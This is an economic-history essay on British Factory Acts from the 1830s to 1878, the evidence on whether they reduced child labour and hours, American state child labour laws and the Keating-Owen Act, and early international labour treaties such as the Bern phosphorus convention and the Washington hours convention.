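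In 1867 a manufacturer wrote that nineteen-twentieths of earthenware makers, himself included, had opposed the Act at first, and that the same proportion would now be unwilling to lose it. By his estimate, only nine of the 180 factories had favoured the Act at first, fewer than had signed the memorial. Either he exaggerated, or some of the signatories opposed the law they eventually got.

### The workshop next door

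The commission found employers in other trades who wanted a law. In hosiery, only 4,063 of some 120,000 workers came under the Factory Acts, and the masters favoured regulation. Einstein, a witness from the dressmaking trade, said that shorter hours had to be general and that moral pressure could not achieve this. Some Birmingham metal manufacturers had adopted the factory day of ten and a half hours without waiting for a law. They may have expected one soon, but their decision shows that competition did not force every firm to work longer.

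A law for factories alone would have left out the places with the worst conditions. In Birmingham the commissioners found that children started younger and worked longer in small shops, where masters with little business took orders when they could get them. The same article might be made in a steam-powered factory, a workshop of thirty people or a family's back room. The commissioners warned that regulating only the factories would be unfair to their owners and reward abuses in the workshops. They wanted the factory inspectors to cover both, if the government could afford it.

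Parliament passed two Acts in 1867. The first covered ironworks, glassworks, printing and other listed trades, and any manufacturing premises that employed 50 or more people. The second covered workshops that employed fewer.

| | Factories under the first Act | Workshops under the second Act |
|---|---|---|
| Women and young persons | 10½ hours' work, normally between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 10½ hours' work, between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. |
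| Children | Half-time, within the factory day | 6½ hours' work, between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m. |
| Schooling for children | Three hours a day, or alternate days | Ten hours a week |
| Surgeons' certificates | Required | Not required |
| Notice to the authorities on opening | Required | Not required |
| Inspection | Factory inspectors | Local authorities, then factory inspectors from 1871 |

The workshop rules let a woman work her hours at any time in a 16-hour period, which repeated the mistake that had allowed false relays in cotton. Inspectors also had no list of workshops, because owners did not have to register, and many workshops were in private houses. Local authorities largely failed to inspect them, and after four years Parliament transferred the duty to the factory inspectors.

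The definitions left further gaps. The 1864 Act applied where people worked "for hire", so a fustian cutter who employed only his family could work all night, while a neighbour who hired one woman had to send her home at six. The workshop Act covered families, but only in places that the employer controlled, so it missed outworkers, who collected materials from a warehouse and worked on them at home.

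Large employers complained that their small rivals faced looser rules. In March 1867 manufacturers met at the Birmingham Chamber of Commerce and asked for one system for all workplaces, based on the workshop bill. They preferred sharing the looser rules to having Parliament impose the factory rules on everyone.

### The agreement at Blackburn

Marx relates that cotton masters at Blackburn agreed to shorten hours in their mills after the price of raw cotton rose, so that they could buy less of it. The agreement ran for a fixed period that ended around November 1871. While it lasted, wealthier firms that both spun yarn and wove cloth took advantage of the lower output to expand, and made large profits at the small firms' expense. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

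Marx gives no source for this account and does not say that the wealthy firms broke their word. They may not have needed to, since an agreement on hours left each owner free to add machines. Suppose that ten firms have 100 looms each and cut the week from 60 hours to 50. Each firm's weekly output falls from 6,000 loom-hours to 5,000. If one rich firm then installs 40 more looms, it produces 7,000 loom-hours while keeping to the agreement. The ten firms together produce only 52,000 loom-hours instead of 60,000, so the price of cloth stays up. The rich firm sells more than before, and at a better price because the other nine have cut their output.

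A nine-hour law would not have stopped a rich firm from buying looms either. The small employers may have worried about what the enlarged mills would produce once they returned to full hours, and wanted a limit that did not expire. An agreement that every firm kept could still leave some firms worse off, because it restricted only one of the ways they competed.

Blackburn was also a favourable place to try such an agreement, because its masters had formed an association in 1852, according to Yarmie's *Employers' Organizations in Mid-Victorian England*. But they had formed it to resist the weavers' unions, and Yarmie found that opposition to unions was the main thing holding such associations together. Employers could unite to lock out their workers more easily than they could agree to restrain one another, because differences between large and small firms, between districts, and between spinning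 and weaving divided them. Many associations lapsed once a strike was over.

### The Acts of 1874 and 1878

In 1872 textile unions asked for a week of 54 hours instead of 60. Two government investigators, Bridges and Holmes, reported in 1873 that workers now tended more machines, which ran faster, and that foremen earned bonuses for driving the workers harder. They recommended the 54-hour week for women and young persons. A bill to introduce it failed that year, and in 1874 a Conservative government settled on 56½ hours. The 1874 Act applied only to textile factories. It raised the minimum age there to nine, and to ten a year later, and abolished the exceptions that had let water mills make up lost time.

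Everywhere else, the law still depended on a confusing mixture of trade and size. A pottery with three workers was a factory because the 1864 Act had covered its trade at any size, but a maker of metal goods with 49 workers and no engine ran a workshop. The Act of 1878 replaced sixteen earlier Acts and classed a workplace as a factory if it used mechanical power or belonged to a listed trade, however many people worked there. It set a minimum age of ten and a 60-hour week for women and young persons in non-textile factories and ordinary workshops, which could arrange the hours more flexibly than textile mills could.

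The 1878 Act was weakest in the home. It did not limit women's hours in domestic workshops, where a family worked in its own house without mechanical power, and inspectors had no right to enter. Families that plaited straw or made pillow lace at home were exempt altogether. The commission had found children as young as three plaiting straw, some of them at home. But their parents had no reason to ask for a law, and no large employer bound by a stricter law was competing with them.

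### Relief from competition, or a burden on rivals?

The potters' memorial fits the collective-action reading in that its signatories wanted a restraint and said they could not arrange it themselves. They may also have shared an interest in protecting their future workforce. Medical witnesses described each generation of potters as smaller and weaker than the last, and Bruce said the more respectable families kept their children out of the worst jobs, so masters had to recruit from poorer families and around the collieries.

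But the signatories were among the principal firms, and they may have expected a law to hurt smaller firms more. Marvel made a similar argument about the steam and water mills of 1833. Potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle had already replaced the boys at the jigger with steam power, which a large firm could presumably afford more easily. C. B. Adderley, a Staffordshire member, called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad". His remark fits either explanation, because in both the bad manufacturer is one who undercuts his rivals by overworking children.

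The law the potters asked for is evidence against the idea that they wanted to burden their rivals. The large firms' spokesmen asked for something milder than half-time work, which would have been hardest on firms that struggled to find a second set of children or to pay for machines. Large firms hoping to drive out small ones should have preferred half-time work. The Birmingham manufacturers were willing to accept lenient rules for their small competitors if the same rules applied to them. At Blackburn it was the small employers who wanted a law, to protect them from the large ones. These cases suggest that employers mainly wanted the same terms as their competitors, with as little burden on themselves as possible.

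Support for a common rule was also less widespread than the memorial suggests. In the potteries, most firms apparently expected the law to hurt them. Yarmie found that organised employers generally resisted what they called "grandmotherly" state interference, and in 1873 they formed a national federation to oppose the unions' campaign to change the labour laws. When a few leading firms ask for regulation, as some AI companies now do, their request is weak evidence of what the rest of the trade would accept.

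Their later change of mind is harder to interpret. They may have discovered that a common rule left them better off, as it would in a collective-action problem. Or they may have stopped objecting because they had already paid to comply. An owner who had bought machines to replace the boys had little to gain from a repeal that would let a newcomer hire boys instead.

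## What the Acts changed in child labour, hours and output

Historians disagree about whether Parliament forced mill owners to give up a profitable practice or banned something they were already abandoning. The answer differs for the number of children in the mills, the hours each child worked and the hours adults worked.

### The decline before 1833

Children's share of the cotton workforce was falling well before the inspectors arrived. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (Galbi, 1997) cites a survey of 143 water mills in 1788, in which children made up two-thirds of workers on powered machinery. In 1835, before the 1833 Act had taken full effect, workers under 18 were 43 per cent of the workforce in 982 mills. The two surveys may not define children in the same way, but figures for three towns show a similar decline.

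| Share of cotton mill workers under 18 | 1816–19 | 1835 |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 47% | 39% |
| Stockport | 58% | 36% |
| Preston | 65% | 47% |

Galbi argues that mills came to employ fewer children for each man because the first generation of mill children grew up. Early owners had hired children partly because adults new to factories were not used to regular hours and close supervision. By 1818–19, half the workers in a sample of Manchester and Stockport mills had started before the age of ten. The mills had far fewer places for young men than for boys, so many boys left in their teens, and owners could later hire them as trained adults. Galbi compared 63 towns in 1838 and found that mills employed fewer children for each man where the cotton industry was larger. He estimates that the industry's growth explains 40 to 50 per cent of the fall in the ratio of children to men in Manchester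 and Stockport since 1818–19.

These figures mostly cover workers under 18 or under 16, but the Act's strictest limits protected children under 13. Children under 14, who are closer to that age group, made up 29 per cent of the workforce in Galbi's sample for 1818–19. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle cites an estimate of between a sixth and a fifth for the textile towns in 1833. The places and trades do not match exactly, but younger children also seem to have become a smaller part of the workforce while the law was almost unenforced.

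### From 1835 to 1838

The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that technology and rising family incomes, rather than the Acts, explain the long decline of child labour in textiles. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) quotes the figures he took from the inspectors' returns. The number of children under 13 in textile mills fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, although the total workforce grew by almost a fifth. Tuttle reports a second series, from S. J. Chapman's 1904 history of the Lancashire cotton industry.

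| Children under 13 as a share of workers | Nardinelli, textile mills | Chapman |
|---|---|---|
| 1835 | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| 1838 | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| 1850 | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| 1856 | – | 6.5% |
| 1867 | – | 8.8% |
| 1869 | – | 10.4% |

Nardinelli notes in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that the inspectors began to enforce the Act only after the 1835 count. The share of children then fell by nearly three percentage points a year, whereas the share under 14 had fallen by less than one point a year between 1818–19 and 1833.

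The causes Nardinelli proposed worked too slowly to explain this fall. One was the move from water to steam power, since steam mills employed a smaller share of children. He estimated that in 1835 children made up about 14 per cent of workers in steam mills and 21 per cent in water mills. Children were 15.9 per cent of workers overall, so about 27 per cent of all workers must have been in water mills. If every water mill had changed to steam by 1838, the overall share of children would have fallen only to 14 per cent. Even if children had been three times as common in water mills as in steam mills, the widest gap in his records, the share would have fallen only to about 10 per cent.

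Another of his causes was the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine. Galbi points out that it began to matter only in the late 1830s, and Minoletti that it did not become universal in mule-spinning until well into the 1860s. Historians also dispute whether family incomes rose at all in the first third of the century.

The Act therefore probably caused much of the fall after 1835, although the returns may exaggerate the fall. Before enforcement, owners had little reason to hide how many children they employed, since a trade that seemed to depend on children was, Nardinelli thought, more likely to escape regulation. After enforcement, some of the children no longer counted in the returns may still have been working in the mills under false ages.

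Technology and incomes do not easily explain the later rise in Chapman's figures, since they should have kept pushing the share down. Nardinelli thought mills took on more children in the 1860s to make up for the hours lost under the half-time system. The Act of 1844 had also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. In 1874 a new law raised the minimum age but exempted children who had started work before 1875. Many started early to qualify, so the law briefly had the opposite of its intended effect.

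### The children missing from the 1851 census

You and Tertzakian doubt that the early Acts much reduced the number of children employed. They used records from the Greg family's Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. From 1844 the law required mills to keep age certificates and school attendance records for half-timers. The attendance records show which children worked at these mills in the week of the 1851 census. The certificates give their parents' names and where they lived, so You and Tertzakian could look for the same children in the census.

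| | Strutt mills | Quarry Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Half-timers in census week | 174 | 34 |
| Found in the census | 153 | 31 |
| Listed with a cotton job | 96 | 20 |
| Listed as scholars or with no job | 57 | 11 |

The census missed the mill work of 68 of the 184 children, or 37 per cent, which You and Tertzakian round to a third. The omissions do not seem to come from officials refusing to record child labour, since every official with many half-timers in their district recorded at least some of them. Families more often left out a younger child's job while reporting an older sibling's. Even so, the results could be arbitrary. Salome and Jemima Gaunt, both aged nine, started at the Strutt mills on the same day and earned the same wage, but the census calls Salome a "factory scholar" and Jemima just a "scholar".

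If the census missed a third of these children everywhere, its figures for them should be multiplied by 1.5. Correcting only the cotton figure gives 58,000 children under 13 in all textiles in England and Wales in 1851, and correcting every branch gives 72,000. You and Tertzakian also checked the cotton figure against Quarry Bank, which in spring 1851 had 36 half-timers and 165 men and older boys, or one half-timer for about every 4.5 males aged 13 or over. Applying this ratio to the cotton industry gives about 34,000 children, compared with just under 30,000 from the corrected census. They regard the 34,000 as an upper estimate because large mills could employ children more easily.

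They compare their totals with the 33,000 children in the inspectors' returns for 1838 and conclude that the sharp fall after the 1833 Act did not happen. But the number could have fallen by 1838 and risen again by 1851. The sources also differ in whom they count. The census recorded people's occupations, so it could include children who wound yarn at home, whereas the inspectors counted children in mills. Even without correction, the census figures imply about 48,000 children in textiles, so much of the gap with 1838 comes from changing the source.

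The two kinds of source even give opposite trends for the 1850s. Chapman's share rises from 4.6 to 6.5 per cent between 1850 and 1856, while census figures that Tuttle reports show workers under 15 in textiles and dyeing falling from 241,500 in 1851 to 196,400 in 1861. A later summary in *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* (You and Tertzakian, 2026) describes nearly 60,000 children as working in textile factories, but the census cannot show that all of them did.

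The Strutts' monthly staff counts are better evidence because they follow the same firm over time. The numbers of children below come from multiplying each share by total employment.

| March | All workers | Children under 13 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | 1,187 | 212 | 17.9% |
| 1839 | 1,172 | 229 | 19.5% |
| 1840 | 1,170 | 223 | 19.1% |
| 1841 | 1,173 | 258 | 22.0% |
| 1842 | 1,105 | 209 | 18.9% |
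| 1843 | 1,087 | 166 | 15.3% |
| 1844 | 1,059 | 122 | 11.5% |

The share was rising up to 1841, under a law inspectors were already enforcing, but then fell for three years in a row, to about half its peak. The Act of 1844 cannot explain this fall, because Parliament had not yet passed it in March 1844. By census week in 1851 the mills again had 174 half-timers. Despite the drop in 1844, You and Tertzakian see no clear downward trend here, which is a fair description of the years up to 1841.

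These counts begin in 1838, after the steep fall in the inspectors' returns, so they cannot show whether the Strutts had cut their child workforce earlier. The mills were also not typical, because both firms were large and had built beside rivers in the countryside, and water mills employed more children than steam mills. The number of children at the Strutt mills fell after 1860, while children's share of the workforce rose in Chapman's series. If the Strutts departed from the general trend then, they may have done so around 1840 too.

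The records weaken Nardinelli's argument about technology. Quarry Bank had modern machinery in 1851, yet half-timers still made up 9 per cent of its workers. None worked in throstle-spinning, an improved form of water-powered spinning in which threads now broke less often. But 16 worked in winding, 11 in mule-spinning and nine in carding, which prepared the cotton for spinning. Better machines had removed children from some jobs, but the mill's growth had created others.

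You and Tertzakian suggest that large firms kept more children because they could more easily provide schools and organise two sets of half-timers. This would fit the view that regulation favoured large mills, but You and Tertzakian have no comparable records from small ones.

### Half-time work and the adults' day

The evidence for shorter children's hours is stronger. The table below uses an eleven-hour day for children in 1835, the lower end of the usual range that the Royal Commission reported, and a 6½-hour day for those in 1851, the usual half-time maximum. It uses a six-day week for both years.

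| | Children under 13 | Hours a week each | Total hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1835, inspectors' returns | 56,000 | 66 | 3.7 million |
| 1851, census corrected for cotton | 58,000 | 39 | 2.3 million |
| 1851, census corrected for all textiles | 72,000 | 39 | 2.8 million |

Even on You and Tertzakian's figures, the total hours children worked fell by between a quarter and two-fifths. If the census included many children working at home, the fall in the mills was larger. These estimates assume that mills obeyed the half-time limit. Quarry Bank's wage book gives some support for this, since half-timers there earned 1s 3d a week, exactly half the starting full-time wage.

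Jane Humphries's *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010) uses more than 600 working-class autobiographies to study what work meant for children. Robert Collyer, born in 1823, remembered standing at the spinning frames with children of seven and eight for 13 hours a day, and 11 on Saturdays. The law later made some boys who had already started work stop, which Collyer called "a fine breathing space".

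Humphries found that children started work youngest between the 1800s and the 1830s. She also raises the possibility that child labour held down adult wages and so made families depend on their children's earnings. If so, families faced the problem Mill described in 1832 and had their own reason to want a common rule. She found that poverty and large families pushed children into work, but that alone does not prove that child labour lowered wages.

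Most working children worked outside textiles. On You and Tertzakian's main estimates, textiles employed at most 23 per cent of working children aged 8 to 12 in 1851. The half-time rules did not apply to other industries on a large scale until the 1860s, and they never covered farm work, which employed more children of this age than textiles did.

Adult men's hours are harder to trace because the law did not limit them and there is no national series. The best evidence is the spread of relays in 1849, which shows that many owners wanted a longer day until Parliament fixed the hours. In 1872 textile unions asked for a cut from a 60-hour week, which suggests that 60 hours had become normal for men as well. Rising incomes might eventually have shortened the day without a law, but they do not explain why owners kept trying to lengthen it.

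### Cotton after 1850

The ruin Senior had forecast did not follow. Between 1850 and 1860, British mills nearly doubled their use of raw cotton, and exports of cotton cloth roughly doubled. Money wages in the mills also rose.

This growth shows that the industry could prosper under the Acts, but it does not show that the Acts had no effect on output. If workers produced no more per hour, a 60-hour week would reduce output by 13 per cent. An industry that doubles its output in ten years grows by about 7 per cent a year, so two years of growth would make up that loss. The mills could therefore have lost the full 13 per cent and still looked very successful by 1860.

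In the same decade, owners also installed faster machines, overseas markets grew, and the United States supplied more raw cotton. From 1861 the American Civil War cut off much of that supply and left mills idle, although the limits on hours stayed the same. There was also no group of British cotton mills outside the Acts to compare with the regulated ones.

Average wages are also misleading because they rise when low-paid children make up less of the workforce. Suppose children earn 2s 6d a week and everybody else earns 10s. If children's share of the workforce falls from 16 to 8 per cent, the average wage rises from about 8s 10d to 9s 5d, although nobody has had a pay rise. This could explain some of the growth in average pay between the 1830s and 1850.

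### What protected workers lost

At Quarry Bank a child on half-time earned 1s 3d a week less than a beginner on full time, or £3 5s over a year. Half-timers also got no pay rises until they moved to full-time work, while full-time wages usually rose every year. A child under 13 might not have earned the full starting wage even without the law, so £3 5s is probably an upper estimate of the loss. In return the child got at least three hours of school a day, though the quality of the teaching varied.

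Children may also have lost some training. Galbi studied families who moved from southern England to the mills in the 1830s. Among children aged 11 to 15, boys with two years' experience earned 18 per cent more than newcomers of the same age, and girls 26 per cent more. Of the mill managers who gave an opinion in 1833, 84 per cent preferred workers who had started as small children. But some managers thought that starting at any age before 15 was early enough, and half-timers still learned the work.

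The loss of children's wages could also have affected their mothers. Minoletti cites research on Preston in 1851 which found that women often left the mills when their children became old enough to earn. If children brought home less, some mothers probably had to stay in the mills longer.

Women stood to lose pay when their own hours fell. In 1833 Lancashire power-loom weavers, most of them women and girls, averaged about 10s 10d for a 69-hour week. At the same hourly earnings, a 60-hour week would pay about 9s 5d. Even so, when the factory inspectors asked cotton workers about the ten-hour day in 1849, just under 55 per cent of the women supported it. The journalist Angus Bethune Reach, who visited the mills that year, found that women valued the extra time for work at home.

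Some campaigners wanted to remove women from the mills altogether. In 1841 a delegation from the West Riding Short Time Committee asked Sir Robert Peel and William Gladstone for "the gradual withdrawal of all females from the factories". Minoletti thinks the Ten Hours Act must have made employers somewhat more inclined to hire men. This effect is most likely in jobs that men could continue after the women had gone home. Where men and women had to work together, the whole mill stopped at the same time, so employers gained little by replacing women.

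Women were already rare in the best jobs in 1833, eleven years before Parliament limited their hours, so the Acts did not create the barriers that kept them out. Overlookers, who supervised the other workers, earned between 22s and 29s a week in the Lancashire cotton mills, and the records Minoletti examined list no women among them. The best-paid job open to many women, preparing threads for the loom, paid about 12s 3d. Minoletti argues that women were kept out of supervisory work mainly by hostility towards women having authority over men.

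Women also remained a large part of the mill workforce after 1850. At Quarry Bank in spring 1851, 205 of the 406 workers were women and girls aged 13 or over. Across textiles and dyeing, the census counted 780,900 women and girls over 15 in 1851 and 699,900 in 1881, a fall of 10 per cent. These totals probably include hand trades that were losing work to machines, so the fall does not show that the Acts drove women out of the mills.

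## Competition across borders: American states and the first labour treaties

Parliament could regulate every cotton mill in Britain, but not those in France, Belgium or the United States. Opponents of the ten-hour day argued that foreign mills would keep their long hours and take whatever trade British mills gave up. If they were right, a law that stopped British owners from undercutting one another might make them all lose business to foreign competitors.

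### Britain's lead in cotton

The strength of this objection depended on how much cheaper British goods were than foreign goods. Under a ten-hour day, the Ashworths would have needed about 0.58d more per pound of yarn to keep their profit. Suppose British yarn sells for 11d a pound, an invented figure. If foreign mills cannot deliver the same yarn for less than 12d, British mills can all raise their price to 11.58d and keep their customers. If foreign mills can deliver it for 11¼d, British mills must either lose customers or bear more than half the loss.

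Around 1850 Britain had more than half of the world's cotton spindles, and few of its rivals had comparable factory laws. According to the International Labour Organization's *The International Protection of Women* (1921), a French Act of 1841 covered only children, and its penalties proved too weak. British cotton exports still grew quickly in the 1850s. Britain's lead allowed Parliament to act before other countries did, but a country without such a lead had more to fear from acting first. In the 1840s Daniel Legrand, a manufacturer in Alsace, was already urging European governments to protect workers by international agreement.

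### Child labour in the American states

Mills in the American North and South sold their goods in the same tariff-free market but operated under different labour laws. According to the economic historian Whaples, 24 states had a minimum age for factory work by 1900. It was around 14 in the Northeast and upper Midwest, while most of the South had no minimum. Seventeen more states had set one by 1910, but the ages still varied. In 1918 North Carolina let children work in factories from age 12.

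In 1916 Congress tried to impose a common rule through its power over trade between states. The Keating-Owen Act barred a factory from shipping goods to another state or abroad if it had employed anyone under 14 in the 30 days before the goods left. The same ban applied if it had employed children of 14 or 15 at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. The ban covered all the factory's goods, whether or not a child had worked on them, which made it easier to enforce.

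In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the government's lawyers defended the Act before the U.S. Supreme Court by describing a collective-action problem among the states. Whenever a state proposed to restrict child labour, its manufacturers objected that they could not compete with those in neighbouring states that allowed it. States had repealed good laws for this reason, and had rejected or postponed others. The lawyers doubted that child labour was really cheaper, but manufacturers believed it was, and that was enough to hold up legislation.

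A state could not solve the problem by barring goods made by young children. Even if the courts allowed the ban, the state's mills would still compete with those goods in other states and abroad.

A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill at Charlotte, North Carolina, challenged the Act. Under it, one son, who was under 14, would have lost his job, and the other would have been limited to eight hours a day. The Court struck down the Act by five votes to four. Justice Day wrote for the majority that Congress could ban trade in things such as lottery tickets and impure food because the trade itself helped to cause the harm. Goods made by children, he argued, were harmless in themselves, and the children had finished their work before the goods left the factory. Day also denied that Congress could use its power over trade to equalise business conditions between states.

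Justice Holmes dissented. He agreed that Congress could not regulate factories directly, but argued that a valid law on trade remained valid even if it affected what happened inside them.

Congress then taxed companies that used child labour, and the Court struck down the tax in 1922. Two years later Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the states with the weakest laws could help block it.

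Some northern politicians came to see national standards as protection for their states' industries. The historian Lorenz describes how the textile mills of Manchester, New Hampshire, declined after 1920. Their decline led the state's Republican governor, John Winant, to support national labour standards and later international ones.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 barred most factory work by children under 16. It also set a national minimum wage, which according to Whaples made most children too expensive to employ. Like the 1916 Act, it banned shipments from factories that had used child labour in the previous 30 days. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *United States v. Darby* (1941), a case about wages and hours at a Georgia timber company. The decision overruled *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, 25 years after Congress first tried to set a common rule.

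### Moehling's test of the state laws

Most child labour had disappeared before 1938. Whaples gives these figures for children aged 10 to 15:

| Share in work | 1880 | 1900 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 32.5% | 26.1% | 6.4% |
| Girls | 12.2% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999), Carolyn Moehling used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to examine whether state age limits had contributed to the decline in child labour. A minimum age of 14 barred 13-year-olds from factory work but not 14-year-olds. Moehling therefore checked whether employment fell further among 13-year-olds than among 14-year-olds in states that adopted the limit. She then compared the result with states without the limit, in case employment was falling faster among 13-year-olds everywhere.

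The figures below are invented to show how this works. They give the change in the share of children at work, in percentage points.

| | Age 13 | Age 14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that adopted the limit | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| States without the limit | −5 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | −0.5 |

In states with the limit, employment fell by 8 points among 13-year-olds and by 7 points among 14-year-olds, whom the law did not cover. Half of that one-point difference also appears in states without the limit, which leaves an effect of half a point.

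Moehling found that employment of 13-year-olds fell in states that adopted the limit, but it also fell among 13-year-olds who were not covered by any limit. She concluded that the state laws explained little, if any, of the decline in child labour.

Her method could miss part of the effect. If owners responded to the law by hiring fewer children of any age, employment would also fall among 14-year-olds, and the comparison would not count that fall. The laws she tested also applied only to manufacturing. About two-thirds of the boys at work in 1900 worked in agriculture, so even a perfectly enforced factory law could not have removed most child labour. Only about 8.5 per cent of all boys aged 10 to 15 had jobs outside agriculture that year.

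Later laws may have had more effect. Lleras-Muney's *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?* studied people who were 14 between 1915 and 1939. It found that requiring one more year of school, by raising the age for work permits or lowering the age for starting school, increased educational attainment by about 5 per cent.

States may still have been right to fear competition, despite Moehling's finding. Whaples suggests that states may have been more likely to pass laws when child labour was already falling. If so, a limit would have cost their manufacturers little, and cautious legislators could have accepted it without worrying much about competition from neighbouring states. Moehling's comparison also cannot show what a national limit would have done in southern mills in 1900, when child labour was still common there and most southern states had no minimum age.

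### How trade spread labour laws in Europe

European governments heard the same objection. Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, said that Germany could set a normal working day on its own only if it were walled off from the world and economically self-sufficient. *Riding the Wave of Trade* (Huberman and Meissner, 2009) quotes him and gives examples of countries that weakened their laws to compete. In 1891, two years after limiting children aged 12 to 14 to 6½ hours of work a day, Finland raised the limit to 8½ because its exporters were losing ground. Sweden responded by raising its limit for 13-year-olds from 6 hours to 10.

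Huberman and Meissner argue that trade more often spread labour laws than weakened them. They studied five kinds of law, including minimum ages and accident compensation, in 17 countries between 1881 and 1913. They found that a country was more likely to adopt a law that another country already had when trade between the two was easier.

Huberman and Meissner's explanation is that a government could threaten a trading partner with tariffs unless the partner raised its labour standards. The threat was serious for European manufacturers, who often sold specialised cloth in only a few countries, but much weaker against grain-exporting countries, which could find other buyers. Canada's wheat exports, for example, did not fall when Germany started a trade war with it in 1903. Consistent with this explanation, they found no clear link between trade and the spread of labour laws in the New World.

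One of their main examples is a trade war between Switzerland and France in the early 1890s. France took 18.6 per cent of Swiss exports, while Switzerland took only 6 per cent of France's. Swiss exports to France fell by about 30 per cent, and Switzerland gave way, agreeing to limit night work for women and give them an 11-hour day. But a Swiss law of 1877 had already set an 11-hour day in factories, so this may not have been much of a concession.

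Huberman and Meissner's statistical evidence is broader, but it covers when countries passed laws, not whether they enforced them. They also accept that countries with a common language or history may have copied one another for reasons other than trade.

The American states had no equivalent means of pressure, because they could not put tariffs on one another's goods. Massachusetts could not penalise North Carolina for keeping a lower minimum working age, and until 1941 the Supreme Court would not let Congress do so on the states' behalf.

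Governments also tried to agree on standards directly. In 1890 a conference in Berlin resolved that industry should not employ children under 12, or women at night or for more than 11 hours a day. The resolutions were not binding, and Britain did not raise its own minimum age to 12 until 1901. By 1906 France limited women to 10 hours a day and Germany to 11, but the ILO's report lists Belgium, Sweden and several other countries that still had no limit.

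### White phosphorus matches

A second conference, at Bern in 1906, produced the first binding labour treaties. One of them banned white phosphorus, which caused jaw disease in match workers. Manufacturers already had an alternative. According to the *Chronology of the global match industry*, the British firm Bryant & May had acquired patent rights to a "safe phosphorus" in 1900.

Seven countries signed the treaty, according to Hansard (1906): France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. France, Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands had already banned white phosphorus, so the treaty required little more of their match-makers, and it promised to put foreign competitors under the same ban.

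Britain told its delegates to abstain. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, told the Commons that the reasons were too long to give in a parliamentary answer. Parliament then banned white phosphorus matches in 1908, and Britain joined the treaty that December, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909).

The treaty came into force in 1912, and ten countries had ratified it by the outbreak of war. In 1919 the ILO urged the rest of its members to join. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported that 13 more had done so, among them China, India and Japan.

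The United States used a tax instead. A 1912 law charged manufacturers 2 cents per 100 white phosphorus matches and banned their import and export. The American labour bureau predicted in BLS (1912) that the law would end the manufacture of these matches. Officials could apply all these measures by examining the matches, which still contained the phosphorus, but they could not tell from a piece of cloth how old its makers were or how long they had worked.

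The other Bern treaty banned night work by women in industry, which also could not be detected from the finished goods. Thirteen countries signed it, and all but Denmark and Luxembourg ratified it. Britain signed this one, having long ago banned night work for women in its own factories. The ILO's report estimates that only a few thousand women were working at night in the western European countries the ban would affect, so most employers had little to give up.

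The delegates disagreed about how long "night" should last. Several wanted 12 hours, which would have indirectly shortened the working day to 10 or 11 hours, much as Ashley had tried to do in 1844. Belgium, Sweden and Norway would accept no more than 10, and the conference settled on 11.

### The Washington hours convention

In 1919 the ILO's first conference, held in Washington, voted 82 to two to adopt a convention limiting industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. Some employers had wanted something weaker. According to *ILO における国際社会政策の歴史* (石井 2017), a history of the organisation's social policy, a delegate named Guérin proposed a non-binding recommendation instead but lost by 13 votes to two in committee. One of his supporters, the Canadian employer Parsons, pointed out that it was hard for a federal country to turn such a convention into law. The Keating-Owen Act had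 failed for that reason a year earlier.

The large majority did not bind any country, because each national legislature still had to agree. In a debate reported in Hansard (1928), a British minister said that France had voted for nine ILO conventions it had not ratified, Germany for 11 and Norway for 16.

By November 1930 nine countries had ratified the hours convention unconditionally, according to Hansard's *Washington Hours Convention*. They were Belgium, Bulgaria, Chile, Czechoslovakia, Greece, India, Luxembourg, Portugal and Romania. India's limit was 60 hours a week instead of 48. Austria, France, Italy, Latvia and Spain had ratified on condition that certain other countries did the same. Britain, Germany and Japan had not ratified.

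Britain's representatives in Washington, including those of its employers, had supported the convention. But in 1921 the government persuaded the Commons not to pass a law to carry it out. In 1924 a Labour government introduced a bill to ratify it, but lost office before the bill could pass. In 1926 the labour ministers of Britain, Belgium, France, Germany and Italy met in London and agreed on how to apply the convention. Belgium then ratified it, but by 1928 Britain's Conservative government was asking for a new convention instead.

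The two sides in the 1928 debate gave different reasons for the refusal. Tom Shaw, a former Labour minister who had chaired the committee on hours in Washington, blamed the National Confederation of Employers' Organisations, which had published a statement against ratification after the London meeting. The government changed its position soon afterwards. Cotton employers then asked for a 52¼-hour week, although Shaw said the industry had only enough work for 36 hours.

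The government's spokesman said that the convention would make a valuable railway agreement unlawful. The agreement guaranteed railwaymen six eight-hour days a week and paid them overtime for Sundays. A man who also worked on Sunday exceeded 48 hours, which the convention allowed only as a temporary exception under unusual pressure of work. Trains ran every Sunday, so the government expected British judges to rule against the agreement. Shaw replied that the ministers in London had already dealt with this problem. The government answered that they had in effect rewritten the convention, which ministers had no power to do.

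Foreign competition also influenced employers. When engineering workers asked for higher pay in 1925, their employers demanded longer hours in response, because competitors' workers on the Continent worked longer for lower wages. According to a speech in Hansard by the Labour member Arthur Hayday, employers and unions then jointly asked the government to seek an international agreement on hours. The engineering employers apparently preferred a common rule to being undercut, at least when they could not get longer hours. But the employers' confederation opposed the rule on offer.

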